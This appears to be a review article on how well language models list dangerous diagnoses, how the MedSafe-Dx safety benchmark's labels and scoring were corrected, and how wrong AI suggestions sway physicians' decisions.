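| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 33.3% | 4.63 | 26.2% | 3.50 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 32.6% | 4.53 | 26.6% | 3.76 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.4% | 4.73 | 24.9% | 3.55 |
| Physicians who answered the patients | 16.7% | 2.18 | | |

Even the best model left out more than half of the dangerous conditions, although about 80% of each model's entries were plausible. A list that looks sensible may therefore offer little protection. Coverage can be much higher when the case is well described. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), OpenAI's o1-preview named a median of 92% of the cannot-miss diagnoses in 20 teaching cases, though this was not significantly more than GPT-4 or physicians named.

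Rewriting the message lowered coverage for all five models. But the rewritten versions also ended by asking only for the single most likely diagnosis, so a model that listed fewer conditions was doing what the prompt requested. The drop in coverage therefore does not by itself show that anxious patients get safer lists. When Li, Sanchez and colleagues changed one group of features at a time, format and tone each mattered more than irrelevant details or patients' own guesses, but only the combination produced the full effect.

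Coverage of the highly likely diagnoses also fell after the rewriting, from between 64% and 74% to between 47% and 55%. The safety and accuracy figures both fell because the lists got shorter. If the models had been trading accuracy for safety, or the reverse, one figure should have risen as the other fell.

For GPT-5-mini, the returns from longer lists diminished quickly. It listed about four more diagnoses when given the patient's own words than when given a rewritten version, and its coverage rose by 19 points. But the share of plausible entries fell from 88% to 78%, so roughly one of the four extra diagnoses was implausible.

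Li, Sanchez and colleagues also tried telling models to consider and include safety-critical conditions. Coverage rose, but the lists became much longer. On the rewritten messages, GPT-4.1-mini's lists grew from 3.76 entries to 8.42. The researchers judged that this made the lists much less useful and left the instruction out of their main test. They don't report how much coverage rose, so readers can't work out how many dangerous conditions the extra entries added, or how much worse missing a condition would have to be than listing an unnecessary one for the longer list to be worthwhile.

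All these percentages depend on reference sets that models wrote. Two clinicians independently edited the sets for 50 questions. Both removed something from the must-not-miss set in only one question, but both added something in 10, and at least one added something in 28. The sets are therefore probably too short, and a model that names a real danger may get no credit for it. The clinicians agreed on only one addition across all 50 questions. There may be no settled list to compare with, since the patients' messages were often too vague for two experts to reach the same one.

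The physicians' low coverage also needs careful interpretation, because they were replying to patients rather than writing a differential diagnosis for a colleague. Li, Sanchez and colleagues interpret the short answers as the physicians choosing what to prioritize.

### Better coverage without a longer list

Prompting a model to list more dangerous conditions moves it from A towards B, with fewer misses but more work-ups. A more capable system can reduce both. *A safety-oriented hypothetico-deductive framework for AI-assisted differential diagnosis* (Ma, Giuffrè and colleagues, 2026) introduces AegisDx, which divides a diagnosis among several language-model components. They generate a broad list of possible diagnoses, screen it explicitly for must-not-miss conditions, check the reasoning against medical evidence and suggest next steps.

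Physicians had agreed on the must-not-miss conditions for each case from the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. AegisDx put at least one of them among its first three diagnoses in 78.0% of cases, compared with 52.0% for the baseline. Its first three also included the correct diagnosis in 85.7% of cases, compared with 68.6%. A longer list can't explain these gains, because both figures count only three entries. On harder published cases, where AegisDx and the baseline used the same underlying model, gpt-oss-120b, accuracy also rose from 52.1% to 59.9% for *JAMA* cases and from 51.4% to 62.7% for *New England Journal of Medicine* cases.

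In a separate comparison, physicians rated answers from AegisDx and GPT-5 on 43 real emergency notes without knowing which system had written each answer. AegisDx averaged 4.55 out of 5 for safety and GPT-5 averaged 4.31, a small difference but unlikely to be due to chance.

The "at least one" standard is generous, since a list for the knee-replacement patient could pass with heart attack but no pulmonary embolism. AegisDx also adds evidence retrieval and checking to the screening step, so we can't tell from these results which part improved safety. But the results are evidence against the idea that a model must give up exact matches to cover dangerous conditions. In an emergency, the correct diagnosis is often the dangerous one, so a system that finds it scores better on both measures.

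### What plausible wrong entries cost

Each extra disease on a list can lead to another test, so a list that names every dangerous disease is not necessarily the safest. At the American public insurance prices that Wu and colleagues used, a blood draw costs $45, a chest X-ray $33 and a CT scan of the arteries $281, and hospitals typically charge three to four times as much. A scan also exposes the patient to radiation and may reveal harmless abnormalities that need further tests. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) scores models on cost as well as accuracy to discourage them from ordering scans and biopsies indiscriminately.

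More spending doesn't guarantee fewer misses, either. Hulu-Med-30A3, a medical model in Wu and colleagues' test, spent an average of $1,131 per patient, nearly twice the combined price of all the tests in the record, largely because it kept reordering tests that had no result. Four emergency physicians in China who did the same task on 307 translated cases had the highest median bill, at $613, and missed 33.6% of emergencies. They worked in an unfamiliar system, and their individual miss rates ranged from 25.6% to 50.0%, so their results are only a rough benchmark.

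A wrong entry can also delay the right test. Wu and colleagues found that models missed pulmonary embolism and tears in the aorta because they never ordered a CT scan of the arteries once a heart attack seemed unlikely. In the embolism cases, models were right 84% of the time when they ordered that scan and 44% when they didn't, though part of the gap must be because they ordered it when they already suspected a clot. A doctor given "pneumonia, heart attack, pericarditis" could likewise test for a heart attack, find nothing and feel reassured enough not to order the scan.

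Finally, a doctor who sees enough alerts for conditions that are not on record may start to skim. In the *EarlyDx* comparison, these made up about three in four of Claude Opus 4.8's critical alerts. Under Jiang and colleagues' rubric, a response that leaves out a critical element, such as a must-not-miss diagnosis, can score at most 2 out of 5 for completeness if the omission changes the conclusion. A response also loses marks for efficiency if it buries the important points under irrelevant material, although explanation that helps with safety does not count as irrelevant.

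Much of this loss comes from using a single ranking to show both likelihood and danger, but a list can show them separately. *ClinDEF* (2025) gives full marks for a differential ranked by probability, as long as it includes conditions that are highly lethal but treatable, and no marks if it leaves out the most dangerous possibility. *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, a later version of Cortico's safety test, lets a model flag one condition on its list as concerning, wherever it ranks, and scores the flag separately from the diagnoses. For the woman with the new knee, a model could rank pneumonia first, put pulmonary embolism third and flag it. The model would keep the exact-match credit it earns on the many patients who do have pneumonia, and her doctor would still have a reason to order the scan.

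## Do less accurate models prove safer when safety is measured directly?

If a low exact-match score were a sign of safe behaviour, models with lower scores should do better on direct tests of safety. The first version of MedSafe-Dx (v0, January 2026) seemed to show this. The benchmark, from the clinical software company Cortico, tests whether a model escalates the patients who need it. Eleven models each assessed 250 synthetic patients. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 39.2% of cases and passed the safety test in 95.6%, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked it first in 66.5% and passed in 62.4%.

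The other nine models show a much weaker pattern. Across all eleven, the rank correlation between top-1 accuracy and the pass rate is about −0.30, where −1 would mean the safety ranking was the exact reverse of the accuracy ranking and 0 would mean no relationship. With only eleven models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong more than a third of the time. Without Gemini 3 Pro, the correlation shrinks to −0.07. GPT-5.2 had the highest pass rate (97.6%) and middling accuracy (52.4%), while Gemini 2.0 Flash was second from last on both.

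### Why Gemini 3 Pro failed so often

The last four rows of this table follow from the published counts.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Published top-1 accuracy | 39.2% | 66.5% |
| Published pass rate | 95.6% | 62.4% |
| Usable answers | 250 of 250 | 185 of 250 |
| Pass rate, usable answers only | 95.6% | 84.3% |
| Urgent patients missed, usable answers only | 11 of 156 (7.1%) | 9 of 115 (7.8%) |
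| Non-urgent patients escalated, usable answers only | 62 of 94 (66%) | 38 of 70 (54%) |

Gemini 3 Pro gave no usable answer in 65 cases. Cortico Health Technologies counted all of them as safety failures but left them out of the accuracy figure, so they lowered the model's safety pass rate but not its reported accuracy. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx Case Breakdown Analysis* uses all 250 cases and puts the model's accuracy at 49.2%. Across all the models, accuracy measured this way has a rank correlation of 0.02 with the safety pass rate.

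When both models answered, they missed urgent patients at nearly the same rate. For the 80 patients whose main diagnosis was life-threatening, neither model missed anyone in a usable answer. Gemini 3 Pro was less safe in another respect, because it was wrong and overconfident in ten cases and gave unsafe reassurance in ten more, while Haiku did neither. However, most of the gap in pass rates came from missing answers, which would be a serious fault in a hospital but have nothing to do with a trade-off between accuracy and caution.

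The pass rate also didn't account for over-escalation. Haiku escalated 62 of the 94 non-urgent patients, and Cortico counted all 94 cases as passes. GPT-5.2, the top model, escalated 71% of the non-urgent patients. A model that escalated every patient and never sounded certain could probably have earned a near-perfect score.

Haiku's answers included a warning that the information was insufficient in 97.2% of cases, compared with 50.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. A doctor who saw that warning for nearly every patient would not learn from it which patients to worry about. The warning also had little to do with low accuracy, since GPT-5.2's answers included it equally often and were right more often than Haiku's.

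### Faulty safety labels

The patients came from DDXPlus, a public dataset of synthetic patients with 49 possible conditions, each rated for severity from 1 (most severe) to 5. Under Cortico's original rule, a patient needed escalation if any of the three most likely diagnoses listed for them in the dataset had a severity of 1 or 2. In 76 of the 156 urgent cases, only the second or third diagnosis was that severe. A model could therefore correctly identify a mild illness, recommend routine care and still fail the safety test. All of the misses in Haiku's and Gemini 3 Pro's usable answers were among those 76 cases.

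Clinicians who reviewed the models' answers noticed that many of the supposed failures looked reasonable. *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* describes Cortico's subsequent audit of 150 cases. Two AI reviewers, who could not see the benchmark's labels or the true conditions, judged whether each patient needed escalation, and the benchmark's developers settled disagreements between the two. They reached a decision in 142 cases, and by that standard the old labels were wrong in 37 (26%).

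In 25 of the 37 labels, the cause was that DDXPlus assigns each condition the same severity in every patient. For example, it rated anaemia as harmless even in a patient on a blood thinner who had black stools, a sign of internal bleeding. Five more labels relied on dangerous diagnoses that the patient's symptoms did not support.

The old scoring penalised safe answers and missed unsafe ones. When it penalised an answer for missing a serious patient, the reviewers agreed that the answer was unsafe in only 57% of cases. Of the answers they considered unsafe, the old scoring had passed or ignored 43%. The strongest models lost most of their points on answers that the reviewers considered safe. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the reviewers agreed with only 16 of 66 penalties, and with one of the nine for missing a serious patient. Scoring of this kind can make weaker models look safer by comparison because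 it penalises good answers.

### The corrected test

For v0.3, released in October 2026, Cortico wrote new rules, with citations to medical sources, that classify each patient by their own symptoms and history. It set aside cases in which the right decision was unclear. A first check on 250 new cases failed three of the criteria set in advance, so Cortico set aside another group of cases and ran a second check. This time, the rules agreed with the AI reviewers in 196 of 203 cases.

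Twenty models then assessed 900 new patients, 640 with a serious problem and 260 without. Each model saw a short summary of the patient's age, sex, symptoms and history, listed up to five diagnoses and could flag one as concerning. Sending a serious patient to routine care cost 7 points, and so did flagging only a harmless condition. Escalating a serious patient for the wrong dangerous condition cost 1 point, as did escalating a benign patient. The 7-to-1 ratio plays the role of r in the expected-harm formula. The final score is:

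score = 100 × (1 − the model's cost ÷ the cost of flagging every patient as a possible heart attack)

The score weights serious and benign patients equally. Among 100 of each, flagging everyone as a possible heart attack would name the wrong danger for about 74 serious patients and escalate all 100 benign ones, for a total penalty of 174.4. Claude Opus 5.5 missed 1.9 of every 100 serious patients, named the wrong danger for another 5.3, and escalated 27.7 of every 100 benign ones. Its penalty was 7 × 1.9 + 5.3 + 27.7 = 46.3, which is 73.5% lower, so its score is 73.5. A score below zero means the model did worse than flagging everyone as a possible heart attack.

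| Model | Rank of 20 | Score | Serious patients missed | Benign patients escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 | 73.5 | 1.9% | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 68.8 | 2.2% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 60.9 | 2.0% | 40.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17 | 33.6 | 7.7% | 43.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 19.9 | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | −116.6 | 49.4% | 6.9% |

Haiku ranked second of eleven models in v0 but eighteenth of twenty in v0.3. Its low score does not depend on the 7-to-1 ratio. If the penalty for a miss is r points, the total penalty per 100 serious and 100 benign patients is 15.0r + 34.6 for Haiku and 1.9r + 33.0 for Opus 5.5, so Haiku does worse whatever the penalty for a miss.

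Haiku's two results are hard to compare because Cortico changed the patients, the labels, the prompt and the form of the answer between versions. It also ran Haiku without reasoning in v0.3, while most other models used a medium setting. Still, Haiku escalated two-thirds of non-urgent patients in v0 and a sixth of benign patients in v0.3. Its apparent caution in v0 may have depended more on the test than on a stable tendency.

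The order of the top models is also uncertain, because the differences between Opus 5.5 and the next four could all be due to chance. GPT-5.2 missed about as few serious cases as those models but escalated many more benign ones, an error that v0 would not have penalised.

### Misses by condition

A low overall miss rate can hide a high one for a particular disease. GPT-6 Astra missed only 14 of the 640 patients with serious illnesses, but 11 of those 14 had pancreatic cancer. The test included 25 pancreatic cancer patients, so the model missed 44% of them.

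| Model | Serious patients missed | Conditions with the most misses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12 | Sarcoidosis (7 of 8 patients), cluster headache (5 of 8) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13 | Pancreatic cancer (11 of 25) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 14 | Pancreatic cancer (11 of 25) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | Attacks of abnormally fast heartbeat (6 of 25), cluster headache (4 of 8) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96 | Epiglottitis (20 of 25), acute dystonic reaction (11 of 25) |

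Epiglottitis is a swelling in the throat that can block the airway, and an acute dystonic reaction is a sudden muscle spasm, usually caused by a drug. Sarcoidosis (an inflammatory disease) and cluster headache are not normally emergencies, but those patients counted as serious because they also had a warning sign, such as a blackout with convulsions in sarcoidosis, or weakness in the face or a limb with cluster headache.

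No model outside the Llama family missed a pulmonary embolism, a heart attack, angina or a severe allergic reaction. For a case like the woman with the new knee, most of these models would probably prompt the right investigation. The results are not as reassuring about slower diseases with vaguer symptoms. The false alarms were also concentrated among patients with localised swelling. All 18 models outside the Llama family escalated at least 15 of the 18 benign patients with this symptom.

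Cortico also tested whether a doctor's mistaken reassurance would make a model less likely to escalate. It gave seven models the same cases with an added line that stated a harmless working diagnosis. The added line had no consistent effect, although the test could have missed moderate effects on single models. The largest increase in miss rate was in gpt-oss-120b, from 7.7% to 9.8%, but it was not statistically significant after correction for testing seven models.

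### How far to trust v0.3

The new test probably makes the best models look better than they are. The rules excluded about a quarter of the adult patients in the dataset, and their cases were harder than the rest. In the audit, reviewers judged 27.0% of answers unsafe in the excluded cases, compared with 14.8% in the kept ones. For the two strongest models in the audit, the unsafe rate was two to four times as high in the excluded cases as in the kept ones.

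Three models may also have benefited from helping to create the test, because it reflects their own medical judgement. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which ranked second and fourth, wrote the reference judgements, and Opus 5.5 helped to draft the rules. Clinicians had not finished reviewing the new ratings when Cortico released the results.

The patients are synthetic, have only one current illness each, and come without vital signs or test results. The dataset is public, so models may have seen it in training. Cortico took the 7-to-1 ratio from research on how many errors emergency triage systems tolerate, not from measurements of harm. The zero point is also questionable, because a simple statistical program that missed 21.7% of serious patients scored 12.8, higher than the blanket heart-attack warning, which missed none.

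### Do more accurate models make safer decisions?

The models' ranked diagnoses in v0.3 could show whether the more accurate models were also safer on the same patients, but neither the methodology nor Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* gives accuracy figures for this version.

Accuracy on another test is a rough substitute. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models on 333 simulated consultations written by clinicians. Each model has 32 turns to question a patient played by another language model, order tests and record a diagnosis. Eight of the models also appear in v0.3.

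| Model | Correct diagnosis, KlinikeBench | Safety score, MedSafe-Dx v0.3 | Serious patients missed, v0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.7% | 73.5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.4% | 68.8 | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 84.7% | 64.2 | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.8% | 50.6 | 5.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 83.2% | 60.8 | 3.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.8% | 61.5 | 3.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.9% | 57.4 | 4.8% |
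| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.1% | 19.9 | 15.0% |

The rank correlation between accuracy and the safety score is about 0.83. It falls to 0.60 without Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which helped to build the safety test. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, and the two tests used different patients. But the more accurate models tended to score higher on safety, which is the opposite of what we would expect if low accuracy reflected safe behaviour.

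Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, measured both accuracy and safety on 300 real patients from a public hospital in Johannesburg. They gave ten models each patient's notes, test results and scans. Pairs of specialists agreed on the reference diagnoses. Three language models then scored each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy and for how safe it would be to treat the patient based on that answer. They also scored the diagnoses that the hospital's own doctors had recorded.

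| | Accuracy, 1 to 5 | Safety, 1 to 5 | Low-scoring cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.36 | 3.50 | 10% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3.17 | 3.34 | 10% |
| Grok 4.1 | 2.98 | 3.06 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.91 | 2.98 | 18% |
| Hospital doctors | 2.72 | 2.54 | 22% |

Across the ten models, accuracy and safety scores have a rank correlation of about 0.93. Some of this correlation comes from the method, because the judges saw only the model's output and the reference, so a wrong diagnosis would tend to lower both scores. The safety score also did not measure whether the model escalated appropriately. Still, the result is some evidence against the claim that less accurate models make less harmful mistakes. If their wrong answers had mostly been harmless near misses, their safety scores should have stayed high as accuracy fell, but they fell too.

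The paper's text describes the last column as the share of cases with a low safety score, but the table's caption refers to a composite that also includes accuracy. On either reading, even the best models scored seriously low in about one case in ten.

Some of those cases may reflect errors in the reference diagnoses. Senior specialists re-examined the 20 cases in which the models disagreed most with the original panel. Nine of the ten models scored higher than that panel when judged against the specialists' diagnoses. However, the specialists had seen the models' answers, which may have influenced them.

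Bassett and colleagues also treated missing answers differently from Cortico's first test. The two Claude models answered only about 65% of cases, mainly because they accepted no more than 100 images, and Bassett and colleagues excluded the unanswered cases from the models' scores. Cortico's v0 rule would have counted the cases missed because of the image limit as safety failures.

### When accuracy rises but safety does not

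None of this means that a more accurate system is always safer. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, gave 34 open models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions, in text only. A radiologist had marked in advance which wrong options could lead to serious harm if a doctor acted on them. The models answered each question in six conditions, which differed in the information that came with it:

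- **No help:** only the question and its options.
- **Long context:** as much retrieved text as the model could take in.
- **Simple search:** text from one search of Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference.
- **Multi-step search:** a report that another AI system compiled from several searches of the same site.
- **Expert note:** a short explanation by a radiologist who knew the answer.
- **Expert note with a distraction:** the same explanation plus one misleading or irrelevant sentence.

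The table gives averages over the 34 models. A dangerously overconfident answer is a wrong and harmful answer the model gives consistently when asked the same question repeatedly. The last column can be calculated from the first two.

| Condition | Correct | High-risk errors | Dangerously overconfident | High-risk share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 45% |
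| Long context | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% | 41% |
| Simple search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% | 40% |
| Multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% | 47% |
| Expert note with a distraction | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% | 47% |
| Expert note | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 44% |

The paper's title overstates how far safety diverges from accuracy. High-risk errors made up 40% to 47% of all errors in every condition, so they mostly fell as accuracy rose. The exception was the move from simple to multi-step search. Accuracy rose by 2.1 points, but high-risk errors also rose slightly, and dangerous overconfidence rose from 5.7% to 8.0%, about five more questions out of 200 for the average model. This may be because a tidy report steered the models towards the same wrong answer each time. Compared with no help at all, multi-step search reduced dangerous overconfidence in 14 models and increased it in 18.

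The models' consistency was a poor warning of high-risk errors. With multi-step search, their consistency averaged 96.8 out of 100 when they were right and 93.0 when they made a high-risk error. More accurate models were no less consistent in their mistakes. A vote among models did not solve the problem either. When the models had no help, all three in a group chose the same wrong option for 5.9% of questions.

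These small differences depend heavily on one radiologist's opinion of what counts as high-risk, and a second radiologist agreed with only 59.8% of the first's labels. The study shows that a model can be more accurate without being safer, which is a much weaker claim than saying that a less accurate model is safer.

KlinikeBench gives a clearer example of accurate models that miss essential clinical steps. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 90.7%, but Opus 5 fully completed only 29.4% of consultations, the highest rate of any model tested. Full completion required the correct diagnosis, every essential question and every required action, such as ordering a particular test. As in the PrIME-LLM study, all-or-nothing scoring exaggerates the gap, because a typical case had four essential questions and five required actions, and missing any one of them ruled out full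 completion.

The separate scores for diagnosis and required actions are more informative. Across the 31 models, they have a rank correlation of about 0.5, so the more accurate models were usually more thorough as well. GPT-5.3-codex and Gemini 3.7 Flash are an exception that fits the argument for reading low scores as safe behaviour. GPT-5.3-codex diagnosed 84.4% of patients correctly but took all the required actions in only 8.7% of cases, while Gemini 3.7 Flash diagnosed 79.9% correctly and took them all in 53.5%.

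DeepSeek-V4-Pro was not thorough overall, although its questioning could make it look careful. It asked 87.8% of the essential questions, nearly as many as Opus 5, but took all the required actions in only 13.8% of cases. It reached the correct diagnosis in only 29.4% of consultations, compared with 63.9% from a written summary, so it had some diagnostic knowledge that it failed to use in conversation.

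The step limit may explain some of the incomplete consultations. When Fang, Li and colleagues raised it to 45 steps in a sample of 50 cases, Grok 4.7's completion of required actions rose from 46% to 80%. The checker looks only for the name of the required action, so it doesn't assess whether the model used the result sensibly. The study did not measure harm to patients.

Asking clinicians which model they prefer won't necessarily identify the safer one. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues analysed 18,685 comparisons that 736 clinicians made between answers from 13 models. The clinicians also rated answers for harmfulness and accuracy, and models they often preferred could still have substantial rates of harmful or inaccurate answers. These failures varied by medical specialty, so a model's overall popularity could hide a serious weakness in one specialty.

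## What happens to clinicians when the list lacks the correct diagnosis?

A list that omits the correct diagnosis does no harm until somebody acts on it. The clinician may think of the correct diagnosis independently, or may order the right test anyway. So whether "pneumonia, heart attack, pericarditis" is a safe answer for the woman with the knee replacement depends partly on how her doctor uses it.

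### Routes to harm

The doctor might anchor on the first entry, which means starting from it and adjusting too little. If pneumonia is at the top, the faint shadow on the patient's X-ray looks like an infection, and the infection seems to explain her low oxygen. Ranking the list probably makes this worse, because doctors use the order to decide where to look first.

The doctor might also stop searching too early. Three heart and lung conditions look like a reasonable set of causes for chest pain, and ten would look even more complete. A longer list is more likely to include the right diagnosis, but when it doesn't, its length can lead the doctor to think wrongly that nothing has been overlooked.

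A doctor who had already thought of pulmonary embolism might drop the idea because the model didn't list it. Some loss of confidence is reasonable. Suppose the doctor puts the chance of an embolism at 30%, and the model lists embolism for 80% of patients who have one and for 30% of similar patients who don't. If the model leaves it out, the chance becomes:

(0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.11

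An 11% chance of embolism still justifies the scan under the 9% threshold from the earlier example. If the model misses half of all embolisms in patients like her, the chance is 23%. A doctor would be wrong to treat the omission as ruling the disease out, and few doctors know how often a model misses a particular disease.

Finally, the list can influence which tests the doctor orders. *Evidence Is All You Need* (2024) reports a study in which medical students and emergency residents chose scans for simulated patients. Seeing a language model's recommendation made their choices about 14 percentage points more likely to match it. Their accuracy rose by about 8 points, but bad recommendations could influence orders in the same way.

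A fluent explanation could strengthen all these effects. If the model links each symptom to pneumonia, the doctor has less reason to doubt the first entry, keep searching or order a different test.

### Rare blood diseases

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 28 physicians at a Chinese hospital five cases each. The physicians diagnosed each case first from the admission record alone, then after seeing ten suggestions from OpenAI's o1, and again after reading the model's reasoning. In an earlier phase of the study, the preview version of o1 had included the correct diagnosis among its ten suggestions for 70.3% of 158 patients.

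After seeing the suggestions, physicians who had recently finished their training and senior physicians from other specialties improved significantly, but blood specialists did not. The groups then no longer differed significantly. Adding the reasoning brought no significant further gain.

Yu and colleagues also warn that lists without the correct diagnosis, which they call "biased", may mislead clinicians. The odds that a physician's answer stayed unchanged or got worse were about 46 times as high when the list lacked the correct diagnosis as when it contained it. The estimate is extremely imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 5,868. Showing the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect.

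The odds ratio mainly shows that a list without the correct diagnosis rarely helps, and it is weaker evidence that such a list misleads physicians than it sounds. To count as improved, a physician had to give the correct diagnosis, which is much harder when the list doesn't contain it. The category "unchanged or declined" also combines physicians who kept a right answer, kept a wrong one or gave up a right one, and only the last group was clearly misled.

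The physicians rated these lists poorly, but they already knew the true diagnosis, so the ratings don't show that they would have recognised a bad list in time.

### Rare orthopaedic diseases

A larger study was more reassuring. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked 42 orthopaedic physicians to diagnose 40 written cases, each of a different disease. They then saw Claude Sonnet 4.5's main diagnosis and five alternatives for each case, and answered again the same day. Average accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-career physicians and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. Of the 1,680 answers, 435 changed from wrong to right and none changed from right to wrong.

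But the study barely tested what happens when the model is wrong. Claude's main diagnosis was incorrect in only four cases, and in all four, most physicians in both groups had already been wrong without it. In any one of those cases, at most 20 of the 42 physicians could have switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The physicians had also just committed to an answer, and the researchers had warned them that the suggestions might be wrong. Seeing the same cases twice in one day may also have inflated the improvement.

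One of the four cases shows that physicians can look past the first diagnosis listed. The patient had asphyxiating thoracic dystrophy, a rare disorder in which a narrow chest restricts breathing. Claude's main diagnosis was wrong, but its alternatives included the right one. After seeing these alternatives, most senior physicians gave the right diagnosis, while most mid-career physicians did not. In the other three cases, most physicians in both groups remained wrong.

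The physicians more often made the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice. They gave a wrong final answer 437 times. Claude's four wrong diagnoses can account for at most 168 of these (4 cases × 42 physicians). So at least 269 times, a physician saw the correct diagnosis listed as the model's first choice and did not adopt it.

### Separating right advice from wrong

A rise in average accuracy can hide cases in which physicians gave up right answers, so Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) reported these separately from corrected answers in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, saw a model's answer with the sources it cited, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones.

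In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, thirteen family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant built on GPT-4o produced suggestions in every consultation, but physicians could see them only in the consultations randomly assigned to AI assistance. The hidden suggestions are a useful control because they show how often physicians would have agreed with the model anyway.

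| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatology physicians who disagreed with the model and switched to another answer | 64% became right | 35% became wrong |
| Family physicians whose first diagnosis matched the hidden suggestion | 64% | 40% |
| Family physicians whose first diagnosis matched the visible suggestion | 82% | 57% |

Seeing the model's suggestion increased family physicians' agreement with it by 18 percentage points when it was right and 17 points when it was wrong. They seem to have followed the model without much regard for whether it was correct, although the increase for wrong suggestions could be due to chance (P = 0.09). The 57% agreement with wrong suggestions would be misleading on its own, since physicians reached the same wrong diagnosis 40% of the time without seeing the suggestion.

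Assistance still helped overall, because the suggestions were right more often than wrong. After adjustment for differences between physicians and cases, assisted physicians had the correct diagnosis among their final three in 75% of consultations, compared with 62% for unassisted physicians. In the easiest quarter of cases, however, assisted physicians did 8 percentage points worse. That may partly be an artefact, because the researchers classed a case as easy if unassisted physicians had done well on it. One of the study's three authors works for the assistant's developer.

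Chanda and colleagues' figures also allow a rough estimate of how accurate a model must be to help. A model that was right less than about 57% of the time would lower physicians' accuracy, assuming they kept reacting to advice in the same way and their mistakes were independent of the model's. Physicians would probably learn to distrust such a model, but they might not notice that a generally accurate model was poor on one group of diseases.

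Low overall rates of harm can be misleading for a similar reason. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) tested an image model with pathologists and found that they adopted a harmful error from it in 12 of 5,264 assisted observations (0.2%). But the model's prediction was wrong in only 120 of those observations. If all 12 harmful errors came from these 120, as the definition implies, the rate of harm was 10% when the model was wrong.

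### Deliberately wrong advice

Models are often right, so researchers sometimes create errors deliberately to study their effect. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

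| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60 points |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37 points |

Experience helped considerably, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time. Comparing their accuracy with correct and wrong suggestions somewhat exaggerates the harm from wrong ones, because the radiologists would probably have been less accurate with no suggestion than with a correct one. A single suggested rating may also be harder to resist than a list of possibilities.

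*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice also made participants significantly less accurate than those working without AI. The review adds that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more when an answer is hard to check. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate.

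In the most relevant trial for language models, Chanda and colleagues reported that a model's flawed suggestions made physicians less accurate even though they had training in AI. A general warning that models make mistakes may therefore not be enough.

Errors by diagnostic software have also led to unnecessary treatment. *Black Box Warning*, an article on infectious-disease consultations, cites a study of heart tracings that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots.

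Early success does not always make clinicians trust a system too much. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes an experiment in which physicians saw either correct or incorrect suggestions first. The order made no difference to how readily they accepted later suggestions, but they were better at accepting correct diagnoses than at rejecting incorrect ones.

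### Reasons and citations

Citations could help a physician check the model's answer, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Chanda and colleagues asked participants whether each cited passage supported the answer, whatever they thought of the answer. When the model was right and the physician wrong, 77% of physicians switched if they judged at least one citation supportive, compared with 34% if they judged none to be.

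Citations that seemed supportive did harm when the model was wrong and the physician was right. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when no citation seemed to support the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. A passage about the relevant disease or drug can seem to support an answer without showing that it is correct.

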